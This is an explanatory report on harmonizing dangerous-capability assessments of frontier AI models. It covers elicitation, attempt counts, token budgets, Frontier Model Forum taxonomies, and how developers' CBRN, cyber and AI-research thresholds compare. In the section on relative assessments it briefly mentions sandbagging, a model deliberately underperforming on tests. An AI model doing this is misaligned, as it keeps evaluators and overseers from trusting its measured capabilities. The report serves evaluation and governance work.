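# Harmonizing dangerous capability assessments across AI developers and jurisdictions

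## Why two testers of the same model can reach different conclusions

A dangerous capability assessment evaluates whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Developers assess their frontier models (the most capable models of the day), and several governments now test many of the same models. These testers use different terms, methods, pass marks and rules. Harmonization is the attempt to align these so that one company or country can understand what another's results mean.

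Standardised evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the AI website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Another reason to harmonise assessments is to make their results interpretable. A minister who receives one alarming report and one reassuring report on the same model needs to know whether the testers found different things or only measured differently.

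### Who tests, and how they came to work together

Governments took up the subject jointly at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met in Seoul and declared their intent to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, and to build an international network for this purpose (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The meeting's fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they renamed it the International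 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network").

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers test their own models and decide whether to release them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit through which leading developers identify common safety practices and share information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about its independence. The EU's AI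 Office has a safety unit. Third-party evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, test models they did not develop. The FMF's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that they can be especially useful in specialised or classified areas where a developer lacks the data or expertise. Standards bodies, including the joint AI committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, draft formal technical standards.

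### From test scores to a verdict

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an assessment usually consists of several evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in some domain, followed by analysis of the results. For biological weapons, assessors first work with domain experts to develop a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. If the experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, the assessors choose evaluations relevant to laboratory skill, run them, and then judge whether the model would remove that obstacle. Two teams can therefore run identical evaluations and still reach different conclusions, either because their threat models differ or because they judge the results differently.

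Developers usually make that judgment against a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They publish their thresholds, tests and responses in policies called safety frameworks. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some frameworks require particular safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, while others call for a second assessment, of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

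The word "help" in such a threshold refers to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. In the design the Frontier Model Forum describes, one group works with the model, a comparison group works with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. The result therefore depends on which tools the comparison group has. These trials also need human participants and take much longer than automated tests, so much of the evidence in an assessment comes from automated tests.

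In automated tests, a model often does worse under default settings than it could. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. Testers who do too little of this will underestimate the model, while those who tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score will tend to overestimate it. As a remedy, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, some 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that the tester leaves untouched until the final run.

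The test itself may also have stopped working. A test is saturated when it has become so easy that it no longer separates strong models. This happened to AISI's suite of short hacking tasks in the first half of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could not show how much further either model could go. A test is contaminated when a model has seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Keeping questions private reduces this risk but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

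### One attempt or ten

Suppose that a model solves a certain hacking task in 10% of its attempts, and that a threshold lies at 50%: above that rate of success, the model needs stronger safeguards. Tester A allows one attempt and, over many runs, reports a success rate of 10%. Tester B allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any one of them works. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so all ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success is

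1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Tester B therefore reports 65%, which puts the model well past the threshold, while Tester A's figure puts it far below. Neither tester has made a mistake. Seven attempts would have been enough to cross the threshold, since 1 − 0.9^7 is about 0.52.

The right figure depends on the threat. B's figure fits an attacker who can see at once whether an intrusion has worked and who loses nothing by failing. A's is closer for an attacker who gets only one try before the defenders notice. A threshold of "50% success" that does not specify the number of attempts leaves the choice of figure to the tester.

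Readers also can't reliably convert one figure into the other, because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Suppose a model scores 10% on a suite of 100 tasks with one attempt each. If it has an independent 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts per task raise its score to about 65%. If it always solves the same ten tasks and no others, its score stays at 10%. Readers need the record of individual attempts to tell which case applies.

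AISI's results include a real example. The institute gave a newer version of Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of its two cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. The model completed one range in six of its ten attempts and the other, "Cooling Tower", in three. Three out of ten would fall short of a 50% threshold. But AISI reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so an assessor asking whether a model can complete it at all would have changed their answer from no to yes.

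### Other choices that move a result

Two testers can get different scores from the same model because they set different token budgets or allow different numbers of attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It varied the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write before the tester stops it. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a far larger increase in the budget added 0.3 points. Letting a model submit further answers to the same problem, with credit if any was correct, added between 6 and 17 points depending on the benchmark.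 Because these effects differ so much between benchmarks, no general correction will make two testers' scores comparable.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software in which testers usually run a model so that it can use tools and work in steps. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to its instructions to the model, its scaffold and its token budget. Scores can vary even on a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces such gaps to how testers set up the benchmark and access the model, and The Decoder reports from the same research that one model scored from 74 to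 80 percent depending on configuration.

Two testers can also reach different conclusions if only one of them tests the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same zero as one that lacks the knowledge to answer. A test measures what the model can do if safeguards are off, and what an ordinary user could get out of it if they are on. Both are reasonable to measure, but a developer that tests an unrestricted version should not expect its scores to match those of an outsider who has only the public one.

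The grader may be a person, a program or another language model working from a marking scheme, and a strict grader will score the same answers differently from a lenient one, so the Network advises testers to check automated graders against human judgments on a sample.

Finally, two testers may be testing different versions of a model under the same name. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview covered an earlier version than the one that completed both cyber ranges. Cloud providers may also serve versions of the same model that differ in ability, for instance because one provider has compressed it to save money.

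If testers agreed on one set of conditions, their results would be easier to compare but could understate what models can do. AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates their capabilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a fixed cap understates capability more with each generation.

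The Network's guide settles part of the problem. It tells testers who want to compare models to always grade them in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings from model to model when the aim is to find out what each can do. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on the tester's skill at prompting. McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting performance over a wide range of budgets instead of at a single budget. This would let two testers compare their results wherever their budgets overlap, but the tests would cost much more to run.

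### What there is to harmonize

Developers and governments can try to align four things, and each is harder than the one before.

The first reason is that testers don't share a vocabulary. Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found in 2024 that there was no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one, or on what counts as red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Even a term as basic as "evaluation" has more than one meaning. The Network defines it as a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model, but acknowledges in its guide that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Agreeing on definitions is comparatively easy, because it doesn't require anyone to change a test or hold back a product.

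Methods are the choices described above, namely the number of attempts, the budget, the grader and what to record. In January 2026, CAISI, the US centre, judged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The Network's first guide followed in July. Its scope is narrow for finding dangerous capabilities, because it leaves out uplift trials, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the specific difficulties of testing models that act on their own over long tasks. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, records that Network members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be or whether evaluations should be based on a model of how harm would occur.

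To reach the same finding, two institutes need the same version of the model, comparable access to it, and enough detail about each other's tests to trace a discrepancy. In the most dangerous fields, that detail is what they are least willing to publish. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for combining openness about methods with "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive CBRN and cyber material.

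Finally, two authorities may agree that a model solves a task 65% of the time and still disagree about what to do, because one has set its threshold at 50% and the other at 80%. Better measurement cannot resolve this disagreement, because the thresholds reflect how much risk each authority is prepared to accept, and for what benefit.

Much discussion of cooperation also confuses sharing, comparability and mutual recognition. Sharing means that testers give each other information, test questions or findings, and the Seoul statement is largely about this. Results are comparable when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models and not to the testers. Testers A and B could share everything and still report figures of 10% and 65% that nobody can compare. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test results or approvals instead of repeating the work. This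 requires confidence in the other tester's competence and independence, and usually some legal basis for relying on work done abroad. An authority may find a foreign institute's results fully comparable with its own and still have to repeat the test because its law does not let it rely on them.

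## The Frontier Model Forum's shared vocabulary for risks and tests

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published two taxonomies of safety tests, and it has since added terms for risks, thresholds and outside testing. The FMF's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described evaluations at the time as differing "substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". If developers describe their tests in the same terms, outsiders can at least tell whether two results come from the same kind of test.

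### Who writes the definitions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in June 2026, when the executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress (*The AI Security Landscape*). No Chinese or European developer belonged. According to the FMF's *Our mission*, members fund the organisation through fees and have representatives on its board, and it does not lobby. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify with a model that is some months behind the current leader.

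The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) bases its documents on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms, and takes comments from outside researchers "where possible", according to its July 2024 *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Biologists and other outside experts also contributed to the biology taxonomy. The resulting definitions mostly record what the member firms already do, and the FMF doesn't present them as mandatory standards.

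### Kinds of test

The FMF distinguishes three methods. A benchmark evaluation is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that testers can repeat on different models. In a red-teaming exercise, testers (usually human experts) probe a model and adapt to its answers, often playing an attacker. The third method is a controlled trial, which uses a comparison group to study the people who use a model, while the other two methods study the model itself.

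The pre-deployment taxonomy also sorts tests by objective. A maximal capability evaluation measures the upper limit of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and testers may use any tool that helps, including further training. A safeguard evaluation tests which harmful abilities users can still reach once the safeguards are on. An uplift study measures uplift, usually through a controlled trial.

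What counts as "maximal" in a capability evaluation depends on the attacker that testers assume. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to assume a particular one, such as someone who misuses the public service, or someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. Two developers can therefore both report a maximal capability evaluation while assuming attackers of very different strength.

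In its biology taxonomy, published the same day, the Frontier Model Forum keeps the three methods but adds four domains, which describe what a test is about:

- Scientific knowledge: general biological facts and concepts.
- Scientific reasoning: multi-step research tasks, such as reviewing literature or interpreting figures.
- Hazardous biological knowledge: the detailed knowledge someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat. The FMF names six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification.
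- Automated processes: whether a model can carry out or outsource such steps itself, and not only explain them.

The two taxonomies are not fully consistent. Safeguard evaluation is an objective in one, but in the other it is both a type of benchmark and an extra label that testers can attach to a test in any domain.

### Kinds of assessment

An assessment also needs an argument that connects test results to a conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three common arguments, which it calls relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments.

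In a relative capability assessment, a developer infers a new model's risk by comparing the model with one it has already assessed. If the developer judged the older model safe enough to release without special safeguards, and the new model scores consistently lower on a range of relevant tests, the developer concludes that the new model is safe enough too, without measuring the danger directly. By the same reasoning, if the older model was acceptable only because of particular safeguards, a new model of similar ability is acceptable with similar safeguards.

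This comparison requires few resources because it can rely on automated benchmarks, but it is valid only if benchmark scores rise and fall with the dangerous ability. The developer also has to prompt both models in the same way and check that a low score doesn't come from a refusal or from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A new kind of ability can also make the comparison invalid. The FMF gives the example of a new modality (a form of input or output) that could help with laboratory work. It could warrant a thorough assessment even in a model whose general scores are below the frontier.

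Small increases can also add up. The FMF considers a modest rise over the older model acceptable without deeper testing if the new model is still far from a threshold. If a developer allows a rise of three points and compares each release with the one before it, five releases could add 15 points without prompting a deeper assessment. If it instead compared each release with the last model it had assessed in depth, a second three-point rise would exceed the allowance. The FMF notes that developers may set in advance a rise in performance, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment, but this solves the problem only if they count from a fixed starting point.

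Relative assessments are also hard to use across organisations. A regulator who is told that a new model is weaker than its predecessor learns little about its danger without accepting the developer's assessment of the predecessor.

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has a specific ability that experts judge would remove an obstacle to severe harm, such as novices' lack of laboratory skill. Developers often compare the model's performance with that of human experts. This approach fails if experts chose the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker combines two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

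In a threat simulation assessment, people or AI agents work through a safe version of a large part of a harmful process. For example, novices might attempt a harmless substitute for a sequence of laboratory steps, with some using the model and others working without it. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which step is hardest. But these studies are very expensive, and experimenters remove some real obstacles by supplying the goal, the laboratory and the materials. A finding of no effect may only mean that the study had too few participants to detect one.

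The FMF suggests that developers can move from relative to bottleneck assessments, and then to simulations, as the less demanding arguments stop being reassuring. It adds that, in practice, developers often run these assessments in parallel, and that the line between bottleneck and simulation assessments isn't always precise.

### One biology test under these labels

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) as 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

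WMDP is clearly a benchmark evaluation, and more specifically a knowledge benchmark. It involves no human participants, so a high score can't show uplift by itself. Its domain is less clear. "Hazardous biological knowledge" is the natural choice, but the questions are only proxies for such knowledge, so "scientific knowledge" could also fit. The appendix to the FMF's biology taxonomy lists WMDP among 18 public documents that report or mention biology evaluations, but it labels them only by method, not by domain.

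The objective depends on who runs the test. WMDP is a maximal capability evaluation when run on a version of the model without safeguards, but on the public version, refusals will lower the score, so the result partly reflects the safeguards. The kind of assessment depends on what the score is compared with. The FMF lists WMDP among the benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare a new model with an old one, but a developer could also compare the same score with that of human experts and treat it as evidence about a bottleneck.

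Even a full set of labels leaves out the number of attempts, the prompts, the score that would cause concern, and which questions the model answered correctly. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that answers only 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. A tester who looked only at the total would probably find it reassuring, since random guessing on four-option questions also yields about 25%.

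Developers' reports differ in these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each included useful details that the other two lacked.

### What outside testers do

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum sorted third-party assessments by function. In a confirmation assessment, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In a supplementation assessment, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

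These terms help readers interpret disagreements. If an outsider repeats a developer's test on the same model and gets a very different score, one of them may have made an error, but both scores may be correct if the outsider used its own methods. The FMF concedes that outside testers' results are hard to compare because these evaluations lack technical standards. It also acknowledges that other industries have established terms for such work, such as verification and validation, and said a later publication would map its own terms onto them. Its *Publications* page showed no such title in September 2026.

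### Which risks count

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds names four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools allow. The harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. From these features, the FMF sees consensus emerging on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The consensus is loose, because the report claims only that every member's framework covers at least two of these three domains.

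Two other internationally influential lists of risks appear in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report. The Code, from 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The report, which had a second edition in 2026, is a review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts.

| Risk | FMF | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report |
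|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | All four types | All four types | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Part of "advanced autonomous behaviour" | Separate risk | Separate risk |
| Automation of AI research | Part of "advanced autonomous behaviour" | A capability that can lead to a risk | No separate risk category |
| Manipulation | Not among the three domains | Separate risk | Separate risk |

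All three lists include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so testers can compare findings most easily in those areas. Findings on autonomy are harder to compare. Suppose a model can do most of a company's AI research under close human supervision. A developer that follows the FMF's scheme would record this as advanced autonomous behaviour. Under the EU Code, the same ability is a possible source of risk but not itself a loss of human control.

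The FMF's criteria favour sudden or irreversible harms, so gradual manipulation of public opinion fits them poorly. A developer could assess all three FMF domains and still have no findings to give an EU regulator who asks about manipulation.

The same FMF report separates two uses of the word "threshold". The FMF calls an ordinary capability threshold an "enabling capability threshold". An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks whether a model that has crossed an enabling capability threshold is safe enough, with safeguards in place, to train further or release. Members keep their own names for these thresholds, such as Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds", so the FMF's terms serve more to translate between members' terms than as a common vocabulary.

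### Additions in 2026

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) extended its scheme to cyber and added two methods: capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent solves set hacking challenges, and cyber ranges. The domains in the cyber version are skills such as reconnaissance, social engineering, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The method categories overlap, since the FMF lists Cybench as a benchmark although it consists of capture-the-flag tasks.

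The report also shows that the shared labels have led to few shared tests. Of the nine cyber benchmarks member firms cite, only two appear on more than one firm's list. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-Bench Verified, a general programming test. Microsoft cites only SecBench, which no other member cites.

Two briefs from July 2026 widen what a test should cover. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, recommends that testers report results separately for each language and build a baseline for uplift in each. English-only tests may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, and safeguards can be weaker outside English. Uplift can also differ by language, since a novice who can search only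 in a language with little technical literature may gain more from the same model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* concerns AI agents that operate specialised biology software. The combination may have abilities that neither part has alone, so the FMF recommends testing them together. The paper also distinguishes between lowering the barriers to entry, which lets less skilled people do what experts already can, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets even experts do something worse than they otherwise could. A claim that a model "increases biological risk" could mean either.

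### Use outside the FMF, and an objection

Some outsiders have adopted part of the vocabulary. Ackerman and colleagues quote the FMF's definition of a benchmark evaluation in their work on bacterial threats, but replace the FMF's six steps of threat creation with their own hierarchy, which runs from broad categories of activity down to individual prompts. They built it partly because earlier benchmarks neglect matters that aren't strictly biological, such as choosing a target, and don't distinguish between attackers of different skill.

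Ackerman and colleagues also define "uplift" differently from the FMF. They define it as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. For the FMF, an uplift study measures the change in people's performance. A model could therefore show uplift under Ackerman and colleagues' definition but not the FMF's if it gave much better answers than a search engine to a novice who couldn't carry out the instructions.

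An obvious objection is that the companies being tested are defining the tests. Member companies fund and oversee the Frontier Model Forum, which has in turn helped fund new virology and bacterial benchmarks, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues more generally that developers' assessments of themselves are opaque and that frontier AI receives less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance.

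Judging by its documents, the FMF could point out in reply that its staff consult outside experts, publish the definitions for anyone to criticise, and present them as preliminary. Developers also know the most about how these tests work in practice. The FMF does not claim the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, and says that question requires public debate.

This reply is convincing for the names of methods. "Controlled trial" means much the same whoever defines it, and a regulator can use the term without conceding anything. The reply is weaker for the list of risks, because a developer may never test for a danger that isn't on the list. The FMF derives its three domains largely from its members' existing frameworks, so a risk that most members leave out is unlikely to enter the consensus. Governments can use the FMF's terms for tests and still draw up their own lists of risks.

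## How developers' danger thresholds compare

The Frontier Model Forum gives its members common names for thresholds, but each company decides which abilities cross them. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all require stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, but that level differs between frameworks.

### The frameworks and their common elements

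Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind maintains, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. In May 2026, OpenAI also issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements.

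METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most convenient source for the other four companies. It quotes their frameworks as of December 2025, and any of the four may have revised its text since then.

METR checked the twelve frameworks that developers had published by that date for nine elements and quoted the relevant passages. Nine of the frameworks, all except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, contain capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe security for model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Nine state conditions for halting a release, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities in tests.

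The seven companies compared here all have thresholds and conditions for halting a release. Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development, and xAI is also the only one without a commitment on elicitation or on when to test. Companies also cover fairly similar dangers. Of the twelve companies in METR's table, all except Cohere list biological weapons or a wider category that includes them, but only six list automated AI research.

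These counts show whether a topic appears in a document, not how strict the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They also go out of date quickly. METR counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development because of version 2.2 of its policy. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its remaining commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do.

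### Biological weapons

Most of the companies distinguish between helping relatively unskilled people make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. The table lists the thresholds whose wording can be compared.

| Threshold | Who gains ability | To do what | Baseline it names | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, security measures |
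| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy an agent without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | The same protections, extended to more uses |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release, plus security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle unaided | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
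| Google, critical level (September 2025 wording) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled person, or a PhD-level expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a new one in the expert's case | None | Mitigations that depend on the assessed level |
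| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or a PhD-level expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or develop a highly dangerous new one in the expert's case | None | Mitigations that depend on the assessed level |

Meta's framework starts from outcomes. The mildest is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and the worst is a new high-impact weapon in the hands of highly skilled actors. Under each outcome, Meta lists threat scenarios, such as a small cell that can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, and assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" them. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta will stop development. Amazon has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR notes that xAI relies much more than most companies on benchmark scores.

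Some of the differences in the table are only in wording. OpenAI counts a biology graduate as a "novice", while Microsoft counts the same graduate as "medium-skilled" and gives someone with a STEM education as its example. Anthropic's example is someone with a STEM undergraduate degree. All three companies describe much the same person, and each sets a threshold at the point where a model helps that person with a known weapon.

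Other differences can change a verdict. Suppose a model helps biology graduates produce a known pathogen in the laboratory but doesn't help them release it. It would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which mentions only creating the threat. Taken literally, Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deployment, and Microsoft's with delivery, so the model could fall short of both. Google's assessors would have to estimate how much harm to expect from people who can make an agent but can't spread it.

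Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If 10% of graduates could complete a laboratory exercise with the tools of 2021, 20% with an AI model from 2023 and 30% with a new model, the new model's uplift would be 20 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 10 against the 2023 one. Even if all companies used the same baseline year, they would still have to judge whether the uplift was "meaningful" or "significant", because none states how many points would count.

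Companies also disagree about how much harm makes a risk worth tracking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. OpenAI therefore lowered its definition of a severe outcome, at least for legal purposes, but it did not lower the capability at which it acts. The two upper levels for biological and chemical weapons have the same wording in both documents. Anthropic's higher threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

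Finally, the frameworks differ on whether a model's refusal to answer can lower its danger rating. Google defines its critical levels by what a model could do without mitigations, then assesses the risk that remains with them. Microsoft's lowest CBRN level includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about such attacks. On a literal reading, a model that knows how to make a weapon but declines to explain it would be rated low. Microsoft does commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities, so its assessors may well disregard refusals, but the definition of the level does not require this.

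### Cyberattacks

OpenAI again has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

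OpenAI has had to apply the higher threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its activity, and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. Twenty-seven days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

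The Preparedness Framework is stricter on paper. It calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 text contains no such standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, criticised this gap. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model required when it already had one. The threshold prompted a public warning, a partial pause and tighter security, but a rival could not have learned from the framework how to match this response.

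The top cyber tier in the document for regulators uses the same wording as the Critical threshold. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should define at least one tier that the model has not reached. That suggests OpenAI needs another tier above the one Astra has reached.

Anthropic's current policy sets thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for cyber capability. Anthropic still tests for cyber capability and filters cyber requests. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all treat cyberattacks as a threat in their frameworks, and xAI includes them under malicious use.

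### Automated AI research

Several companies have a threshold for AI systems taking over the research that improves AI, because this could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. These are the most quantitative of all the thresholds, but they are hard to compare.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled its pace and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Two years' worth is then

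9 × 9 = 81,

so an 81-fold gain in one year would count as double the pace.

AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months, or if it is a research agent better than any human scientist. Anthropic's illustrative baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so five times that pace would give a yearly gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. If both companies started from the same normal pace and Anthropic's other conditions held, a company whose progress had sped up threefold could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

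OpenAI's High level is far easier to reach. A model only has to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, measured against how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI's High level and the first of Anthropic's two tests refer to each company's own staff. This is practical because a developer can observe its own research more easily than anyone else's. Google says it may use its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But the same model could replace the researchers at one company and not at another that organises its work differently. An outside tester would also need access to a company's internal records to check the result.

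### One finding, two verdicts

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 shows how a single finding can lead to different conclusions. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 has not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It adds that this was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

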